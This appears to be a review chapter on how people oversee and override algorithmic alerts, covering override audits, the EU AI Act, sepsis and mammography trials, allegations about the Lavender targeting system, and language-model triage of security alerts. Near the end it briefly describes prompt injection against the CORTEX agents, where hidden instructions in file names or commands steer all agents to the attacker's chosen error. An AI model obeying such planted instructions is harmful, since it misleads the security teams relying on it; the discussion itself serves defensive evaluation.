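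An inspector who visits a workplace that the tool didn't flag finds out whether she was right, but if she dismisses an alert, nobody finds out unless the organisation checks some of the dismissed cases at random. Dismissals are justified as long as the share of dismissed workplaces in breach is below the tool's cut-off. If the cut-off is 10%, 30 random checks that find no breaches are enough, by the rule of three, to put the upper 95% confidence limit on that share at about 10%.

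Grouping the results by the reason for the override is better than grouping them by inspector. The bail judges averaged about 600 cases each, and Angelova and colleagues still could not reliably tell how good any individual judge was. A typical inspector has far fewer cases. But suppose inspectors across the whole agency dismiss some alerts because the machine has gone and others because the owner seems cooperative, and the agency rechecks 40 of each. If it finds one breach in the first group and nine in the second, it should keep accepting the first reason and stop accepting the second. It should also consider adding machine disposals to the model's data, so that inspectors no longer need to override for that reason.

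If operators have to give a reason only when they override the score, agreeing with it is easier, especially at the end of a long shift. An organisation can reduce this pressure by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where the operator followed the score. Where a wrong dismissal could be fatal, as with sepsis, someone has to recheck the dismissal within minutes, or the hospital has to judge the dismissal by what later happened to the patient.

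### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and decide to disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the Act allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

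These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them a few days before that. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, credit, law enforcement, migration and the courts. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Both dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. A system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply regardless.

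Some of the tools discussed here won't count as high-risk. Under the Act's recitals, systems that tax and customs authorities use in administrative proceedings should not be classed as law enforcement systems, so a model that chooses tax audits may escape these duties. But an employer can't necessarily avoid the duties by having a manager sign off each decision, because under the European Commission's draft guidance the answer depends on how much the system influences the outcome, as Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) explains.

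Organisations that use high-risk systems must also make sure that the people overseeing them are competent, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). But Article 14 concerns only what overseers are able to do, so a court whose judges resembled those in Angelova's study could comply fully even if their overrides increased misconduct. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest safeguard, since warnings have had mixed results in laboratory studies.

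### The passenger-data ruling

The EU's Court of Justice set more demanding conditions in June 2022 in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19). The case concerned a directive under which airlines send passenger records to national police units. Software compares the records with databases and with preset criteria to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. The Court noted that human review found at least five out of six people the software picked out in 2018 and 2019 to be false matches. The positive predictive value was therefore at most about 17%.

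The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly. A person must review each match individually before the unit passes it on. Member states must give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria, and the units must keep records that let others check whether the review was lawful. If the reviewer's conclusion differs from the software's result, the authorities should give preference to the reviewer's conclusion.

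The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria without human involvement, partly because it may be impossible to find out why such a system picked out a particular passenger. This also affects the override test, because a reviewer who can't tell why the software flagged someone can't tell whether the score already reflects what she knows.

### How jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

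Fear of blame can lead operators to follow the score even when their own evidence is better. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. But when it had recommended unusual care, they did not judge the doctor more favourably for rejecting the advice and giving standard care. Following the AI therefore looks fairly safe to a doctor worried about a lawsuit, whether it recommends standard or unusual care.

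In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), participants read about a radiologist who had overlooked a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the brain bleed, about 73% sided with the patient if an AI had found the abnormality, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were about 79% and 64%. Participants who learned how often the AI raised false alarms were more forgiving of a radiologist who had overruled it when it was correct.

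A radiologist who correctly dismisses nine false alerts and wrongly dismisses a true one may be taken to court over the true one, with the alert as evidence against her. These participants read short descriptions and did not hear expert witnesses or deliberate as a jury, so real verdicts could differ. But an incentive to follow the alert is plausible, and there are signs of a similar incentive among judges. Albright found that recommendations of leniency raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, and suggests that the recommendation reduced the consequences of a mistake for the judge. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct.

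If an operator has a good reason to override the score, a record made at the time gives them some protection. A published false-alarm rate also gives some protection, if real jurors respond to it as the participants in Bernstein's study did.

### Allegations of token review in Gaza

The most serious allegations that human review existed in name only concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. They said it had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. The army had checked a sample of several hundred and found that the system was wrong about 10% of the time, but still approved its use.

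The officers said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. One officer said he added nothing except a "stamp of approval".

The Israeli army denied this. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant, and that the system in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. The officers are anonymous, and outsiders cannot compare their account with the army's records.

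If the officers are right, the review could not have worked, because checking for a man's voice catches a woman marked by mistake but not a man confused with a militant of the same name. A 10% error rate among 37,000 people would mean about 3,700 wrongly marked, and reviewing the whole list at 20 seconds each would have taken about 206 hours. A false positive here could kill the person marked and anyone nearby, so the cut-off should be far higher, and the check far more thorough, than for any other tool in these sections.

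Any organisation can check its own records for token review by comparing the share of flagged cases that reviewers reject with the share known to be wrong. If 10% of flagged cases are wrong but reviewers reject only 1% of all flagged cases, they are missing at least nine out of ten errors.

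## Alert workflows tested in the field

In two-stage review, a second person or model checks each alert before anyone acts on it. This check can remove most false alerts, but it usually removes some true ones too. It helps less when the reviewer and the tool make the same mistakes.

### The arithmetic of two-stage review

Suppose a reviewer at the inspectorate reads the file on each of the 650 flagged workplaces before an inspector visits, and keeps 90% of the true alerts and 10% of the false ones.

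| | True alerts | False alerts | Share real | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 160 | 490 | 24.6% | 80% |
| Tool, then reviewer | 144 | 49 | 74.6% | 72% |
| Tool with a lower threshold, then reviewer | 162 | 98 | 62.3% | 81% |

The likelihood ratios of the two stages multiply. The tool's is 16 and the reviewer's is 9 (90/10), so together they raise the odds of a breach from 1:49 to 144:49.

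The review prevents 441 wasted visits but causes the inspectorate to miss 16 breaches. If finding a breach is worth nine wasted visits, the net gain is equivalent to avoiding 297 wasted visits. Since the reviewer has to read 650 files, the review is worthwhile if reading a file takes less than about 0.46 of the resources needed for a visit. If finding a breach is worth more than about 28 wasted visits, the inspectorate would do better without the review, even if reading the files took no resources.

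The inspectorate can make up for the missed breaches by lowering the tool's threshold. In the last row of the table, the tool flags 90% of the workplaces in breach and 10% of the others, for a total of 1,160 alerts. After the review, inspectors find slightly more breaches than with the original tool alone and waste 98 visits instead of 490. The lower threshold also adds 510 files to read.

### When both stages make the same mistakes

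The multiplication assumes that the reviewer and the tool make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on the same file, the same things will tend to mislead them. For example, a long accident record left by a previous owner could make a safe workplace look dangerous to both. Suppose the reviewer would reject 90% of harmless workplaces picked at random, but only 60% of the harmless ones that the tool has flagged. Then 340 alerts pass review, of which 196 are false and only 42% are real. A reviewer who phones the employer will probably share fewer of the tool's mistakes than one who rereads its inputs.

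In this workflow, it doesn't matter whether the reviewer would have overlooked the same breaches as the tool, because she never sees the 40 that the tool failed to flag. Shared misses do matter when the second stage exists to catch what the first one missed, as in breast screening. Two readers who each miss 20% of cancers would together miss 4% if their misses were unrelated, but 20% if they missed the same ones.

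### How many alerts to review

Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, simulated a security team that can review only some of its alerts. In the simulation, 2% of events are attacks, and three detectors together flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. An analyst keeps 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones. If analysts review 12% of alerts, the team responds to 97.1% of attacks and 12.6% of harmless events. If they review every alert, it responds to 88.5% of attacks and 0.7% of harmless events.

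Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that reviewing every alert is not the best policy for detection. They reach this result because they assume the system responds automatically to every alert that nobody reviews, so a review can only cancel a response. In a team where unreviewed alerts wait in a queue, more review would mean more detection.

Even with automatic responses, full review may be the better choice. Among 10,000 events, including 200 attacks, it would miss about 17 more attacks but avoid about 1,170 needless responses. Ignoring the analysts' time, full review is better unless missing an attack is more than about 68 times as bad as a needless response.

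Aljumaily and colleagues recommend reviewing an intermediate share of alerts, but their formulas don't support this. Both detection and false alarms change linearly with the share reviewed, so if each error and each review has a fixed cost, the best policy is to review either as many alerts as the team can or none. An intermediate share could be best if analysts reviewed the most doubtful alerts first, or if they made more mistakes as they reviewed more alerts. But the simulation picks alerts at random and keeps the analysts' accuracy constant.

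### Remote nurses who screen deterioration alerts

Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, built a two-stage workflow for hospital patients who might suddenly get worse. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, studied it at 19 hospitals in northern California. Every hour, a model estimated each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. At the alert threshold of 8%, the model flagged 49% of the patients who deteriorated and raised one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

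These alerts went to a specially trained nurse working remotely, and ward staff did not see them. The remote nurse read the patient's chart and contacted a rapid-response nurse at the hospital. That nurse followed a set procedure to assess the patient and called the patient's doctor, who could order a rescue protocol, an urgent palliative care consultation or both. The remote nurse then followed the case to make sure staff kept to the programme's standards.

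Of the patients who triggered an alert, 15.8% died within 30 days. At hospitals that had not yet started the programme, 20.4% of the patients who would have triggered one died. After adjusting for severity of illness, time trends and other differences, Escobar and colleagues estimate that the programme reduced the risk of death by 16%, with a margin of error from 10% to 22%, or about one fewer death for every 26 patients with an alert. Patients without an alert did no worse, so the programme does not seem to have drawn care away from them.

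This was not a randomised trial. Kaiser started the programme at different hospitals between 2016 and 2019, but chose the order at random only for the first three. The comparison group also includes patients from the year before the first launch. Escobar and colleagues found no clinically significant change in treatments, patients' instructions about resuscitation or how often staff measured vital signs. They therefore can't rule out that a broader change in hospital culture saved the lives. Fewer patients died without a referral to palliative care, but such referrals would not be expected to cut deaths by this much.

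Similar alerts have had less effect elsewhere. Escobar and colleagues cite a smaller randomised trial by Kollef and others, in which alerts to staff shortened hospital stays but changed neither deaths nor intensive care admissions. In a study by Bedoya and others, an automated warning score also made no difference to these outcomes, and ward nurses largely ignored it. But in a British before-and-after study, alerts went straight to a rapid-response team, and deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263 (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017, *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*).

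Kaiser's programme differed from the one in Bedoya's study in its staffing as well as its model. Its rapid-response nurses were on duty around the clock and had no regular patients of their own, so they could answer an alert without leaving another patient. A hospital that copied the model but not the staffing would have little reason to expect the same result. Kaiser also spread the cost of the remote nurses over 21 hospitals, which Escobar and colleagues say may not be feasible for many others.

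### Randomised trials of sepsis alerts

MetroHealth in Cleveland, one of the four health systems in the earlier comparison of Epic's sepsis models, tested an Epic alert in a randomised trial of emergency patients in 2019. Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that doctors and other staff saw the alerts for one group, while the software recorded them silently for the other. The analysis covered 598 patients.

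Patients in the alert group got antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group. Over the next 28 days, they spent a median of 24.1 days alive and outside hospital, compared with 22.5.

The alert came from version 1 of the Epic model, the less accurate one. Yasir Tarabichi, who led the trial, said it tested whether a doctor can do better with the model, whereas accuracy studies test the model itself. An inaccurate alert could still speed up treatment by reminding staff to think about sepsis. Pharmacists liked the system most, according to Contagion, because it made them feel more involved in decisions. They may have helped get the drugs to patients sooner.

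The gain of 1.6 days is surprisingly large for antibiotics that arrived 42 minutes earlier, so chance may have exaggerated it. The trial was also small and took place at one hospital. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review, describes a trial in Thailand with a similar effect on treatment. With a machine-learning alert, 68% of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% without one.

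#### The SCREEN trial in Saudi Arabia

The largest of these trials, SCREEN, tested a simple rule instead of a learned model. The rule raised an alert when a patient had at least two of three warning signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and a change in mental state. Nurses and doctors saw the alert, which led them through an assessment and recommended tests and treatment.

SCREEN used a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward starts without the alerts and groups of wards get them in random order until all have them. Arabi and colleagues published the results in *JAMA* in 2025. Critical Care Reviews' *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* gives these figures for 60,055 admissions to five hospitals.

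| Outcome | With alerts | Without alerts | Adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 |
| Code blue (emergency resuscitation call) | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 |
| New dialysis or similar kidney treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 |
| New multidrug-resistant bacteria | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.88 |

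The death rates were almost the same with and without alerts, but after adjustment the risk of death was 15% lower with alerts. In a stepped-wedge trial, most patients with alerts come from later months than most patients without them. This trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, and 11.8% of the patients with alerts had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. The raw comparison may therefore understate the benefit of the alerts. But the adjusted comparison depends on a statistical model to estimate how many patients would have died without alerts, during a pandemic that kept changing.

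The adjusted effect also looks too large for the change in treatment. It implies one death avoided for every 206 admissions. About 15% of the patients on wards with alerts triggered one, so if only those patients benefited, the alerts prevented about 3.3 deaths per 100 of them. After an alert, 81% of patients got new antibiotics during their ward stay, compared with 72% when the alert was silent, and 14% got intravenous fluids within 12 hours, compared with 7%. The alerts would have had to prevent one death for every two or three additional patients who got antibiotics or fluids. Treating the same patients sooner could explain some of the effect, but the true reduction in deaths is probably smaller than 15%.

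The increases in code blue calls, kidney treatment and *C. difficile* depend on the same kind of adjustment, so they are uncertain too. The increase in *C. difficile* is plausible because antibiotics make these infections more likely. Hospitals that judge an alert only by how quickly patients get antibiotics would count faster treatment as a success even if it caused more of these infections.

### Sepsis alerts without a randomised comparison

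Most studies of sepsis alerts compare patients from before and after a hospital introduced the alerts. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, reviewed studies published from 2018 to 2023 and found 36 of this kind that had no separate comparison group. Only eight primary studies qualified for its full review.

In a before-and-after study, an improvement that was already under way can look like an effect of the alert. *Digital innovation in healthcare* examined the records of 718,000 patients at four groups of English hospitals between 2010 and 2020. The odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after the hospitals introduced sepsis screening. After allowing for existing trends, the researchers found a significant reduction at only two of the three groups that had introduced a screening tool.

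The meta-analysis *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts across 18 studies. Pooling studies reduces random error but doesn't correct a bias they share.

#### TREWS

TREWS, a machine-learning system developed at Johns Hopkins University, prompts clinicians to evaluate each sepsis alert and confirm or dismiss it. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals, all flagged by the system before anyone ordered antibiotics. The adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician had confirmed within three hours than among the other patients.

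This comparison is between prompt confirmation of an alert and late or no confirmation. Every patient in it had an alert, so it doesn't show what would have happened without one. Clinicians may confirm alerts sooner on quiet shifts, when patients get better care anyway, or when the signs of sepsis are clear and treatment is straightforward. Adams and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were, but records contain little about how busy a doctor was.

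Comparing results before and after TREWS would not settle this either, at least at one community hospital. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, based on interviews with 20 clinicians there, notes that TREWS replaced an older pop-up alert. Any improvement could have come from the new model, the new way of responding or the end of the old pop-ups.

#### COMPOSER

In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied COMPOSER, a deep-learning model that predicts sepsis, at two emergency departments in San Diego. If a patient is too unlike those in its training data, the model labels the case "indeterminate" instead of making a prediction. Otherwise, a high risk triggers an alert to a nurse, who chooses a response. The options include saying that no infection is suspected, that treatment has already started, or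 that the nurse will notify a doctor immediately.

Nurses chose to notify a doctor in about 55% of cases and closed only 5.9% of alerts without giving a response. But each nurse got fewer than two alerts a month, so this low dismissal rate is weak evidence of how nurses would respond to several alerts a shift.

In the first five months of COMPOSER's use, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. Boussina and colleagues used earlier records to forecast that 11.4% would have died without it, so they credit it with a reduction of 1.9 percentage points, or 22 lives. But the death rate before the launch was 10.3%, so more than half of that reduction depends on the forecast that the rate would have risen. The forecast may be right, since the five months included the winter, but the lower end of its range was 9.8%, close to the actual rate. A simple before-and-after comparison gives a fall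 of 0.8 points, or about nine lives. The reduction was significant at only one of the two sites.

Faster antibiotics can explain only part of a reduction this large. Patients got antibiotics on time in 84.6% of cases, compared with a forecast of 82.8%. That is at most about 21 more of the 1,152 patients with sepsis, fewer than the 22 lives supposedly saved. Patients got antibiotics much sooner when the nurse said she would notify a doctor than when she suspected no infection, but nurses presumably called doctors about the patients who most clearly needed treatment.

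*Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, a commentary on the study, points to other parts of the workflow. The hospital had agreed on standard responses with staff from several professions, and a team monitored the data and retrained the model if its performance fell. The alert also gave nurses a reason to talk to doctors. Any of these could have helped, but the study had no group with only some of them, so it can't separate their effects. It also didn't follow patients who triggered an alert but had no sepsis, so it can't show whether more of them got antibiotics they didn't need.

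### A language model for doubtful cases

The San Diego hospitals later added a large language model to read clinical notes when COMPOSER is uncertain. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance (2026)*, a conference abstract, compares the periods before and after this change. Clinicians replied "no infection suspected" to 25–30% of alerts before the change and 18–22% after it. The median time to antibiotics fell from 140 to 112 minutes, but this difference could be due to chance. The abstract gives no result for deaths.

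The share of alerts that were rejected fell after the change, but the number may have risen. According to the abstract, there were 2,539 alerts in the 20 months before the change and 1,978 in the eight months after it, or about 127 and 247 a month. If those counts are complete, rejected alerts rose from about 35 to about 49 a month. The counts may be incomplete, though, because Boussina and colleagues had counted 235 alerts a month in the first five months.

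The language model's alerts may also match clinicians' judgments more often because its input includes their notes. If a doctor has already noted a possible infection, the alert will seem right to the nurse but give the team no new information, as could happen with version 1 of the Epic model. The hospital could check this by counting only alerts raised before anyone had mentioned infection in the notes.

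### Scores that decide how many radiologists read a mammogram

In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI score could identify which mammograms need two readers. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software scored each woman's images from 1 to 10. One radiologist read images scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring images.

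Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists in the AI group needed 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. In 2026 Gommers and colleagues added results on interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due.

| | Reading with AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
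| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-positive rate | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Interval cancers are the more important measure because they include the cancers that the readers missed. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the margin of error runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's goal of showing that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%. The result is good evidence that the programme can save almost half of the reading without missing many more cancers, but it doesn't show that the programme misses fewer.

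The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save some lives, but some of the cancers might never have caused harm, and two years of follow-up is too short to tell how many.

The marks on the images probably helped radiologists find more cancers. The sorting may have helped too, because cancer is much more common among images that score 10, and people search more carefully when they expect to find something. Having one radiologist read most of the images can't by itself explain the increase. The trial tested these changes together, so it can't separate their effects.

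In the German PRAIM study, an alert appeared only after the radiologist had made a decision. Eisemann and colleagues (2025) analysed the screening of 463,094 women at 12 sites. The software labelled the least suspicious images as normal. If a radiologist judged an image unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert marked an area for the radiologist to look at again. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women for further tests in both cases.

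The safety net could explain most of this gain. It raised 3,959 alerts among about 261,000 women. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. A gain of one additional cancer per 1,000 women would be about 260 cancers in total. Some of the 204 might have been found anyway, because a second radiologist also read the images.

PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination, and they may have chosen differently when an image looked suspicious. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the software's rating of each image and for who had read it, which deals with part of this problem, but MASAI is still the stronger evidence that scores can safely reduce the amount of reading. PRAIM adds a plausible reason to show an alert after the radiologist's first decision, consistent with the laboratory experiments in which people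 searched an image before seeing any marks.

### Language models that triage security alerts

Language models could review alerts in security centres. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between several language-model agents. One classifies the alert, others look up evidence in logs and user records, and another weighs the evidence and writes a report. The system escalates the alert if any of the checks indicates that action is needed.

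Wei and colleagues tested CORTEX on recorded investigations from real security centres and compared its verdicts with those on record.

| | One agent with the same tools | CORTEX |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score for alerts that needed action | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Reported false-positive rate | 24.9% | 14.2% |
| Median time per alert | 45 seconds | 152 seconds |
| Text processed per alert (tokens) | 4,152 | 23,600 |

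The F1 score combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. If the two were equal, a score of 0.78 would mean that CORTEX missed 22% of the alerts that needed action. The results don't give sensitivity separately, but a security centre would need that figure before letting the system close alerts unread.

The false-positive rate is hard to interpret. Wei and colleagues say they computed it on alerts that the system had judged to need no action, but for which the recorded verdict disagreed. Taken literally, that would measure missed cases instead of false alarms.

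Agents that check one another also aren't independent reviewers, because they read the same logs and a gap in those logs can mislead all of them. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that CORTEX may be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to a language model in the data it reads. An attacker could try to hide instructions in a file name or a command so that all the agents make the error the attacker wants. The test used 2025 models, and newer ones may classify alerts better, but attackers will also adapt to them.

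There is less evidence from live alert queues, and it is less direct. In 2025 Turcotte and colleagues described AACT, a system that learns from analysts' past decisions and closes alerts that look harmless. They reported that in a working security centre it cut the alerts shown to analysts by 61% over six months, with 1.36% false negatives. But AACT uses conventional machine learning, so this result doesn't show how well a language model would do.

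Bono, Grana and Xu of Microsoft reported in 2024 that organisations took about 30% less time to resolve security incidents after adopting a generative AI tool that the company sells. The data came from live operations, but the organisations had chosen to adopt the tool and may have been improving in other ways, as Bono and colleagues acknowledge. A team can also save time by closing alerts too readily, so faster resolution doesn't necessarily mean that more attacks were caught.

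A security centre could run a fairer test on its own queue by having a language model judge every alert and showing analysts the verdicts for only a random half. If it also planted simulated attacks in both halves, it could compare how many the analysts caught and how long they took. Before letting the model close alerts by itself, the centre should have analysts read a random sample of the alerts it would have closed. That sample would have to be far larger than 300. By the rule of three, finding no real attacks among 300 alerts would still allow for up to 100 missed attacks a day at a centre that closes 10,000 alerts daily.
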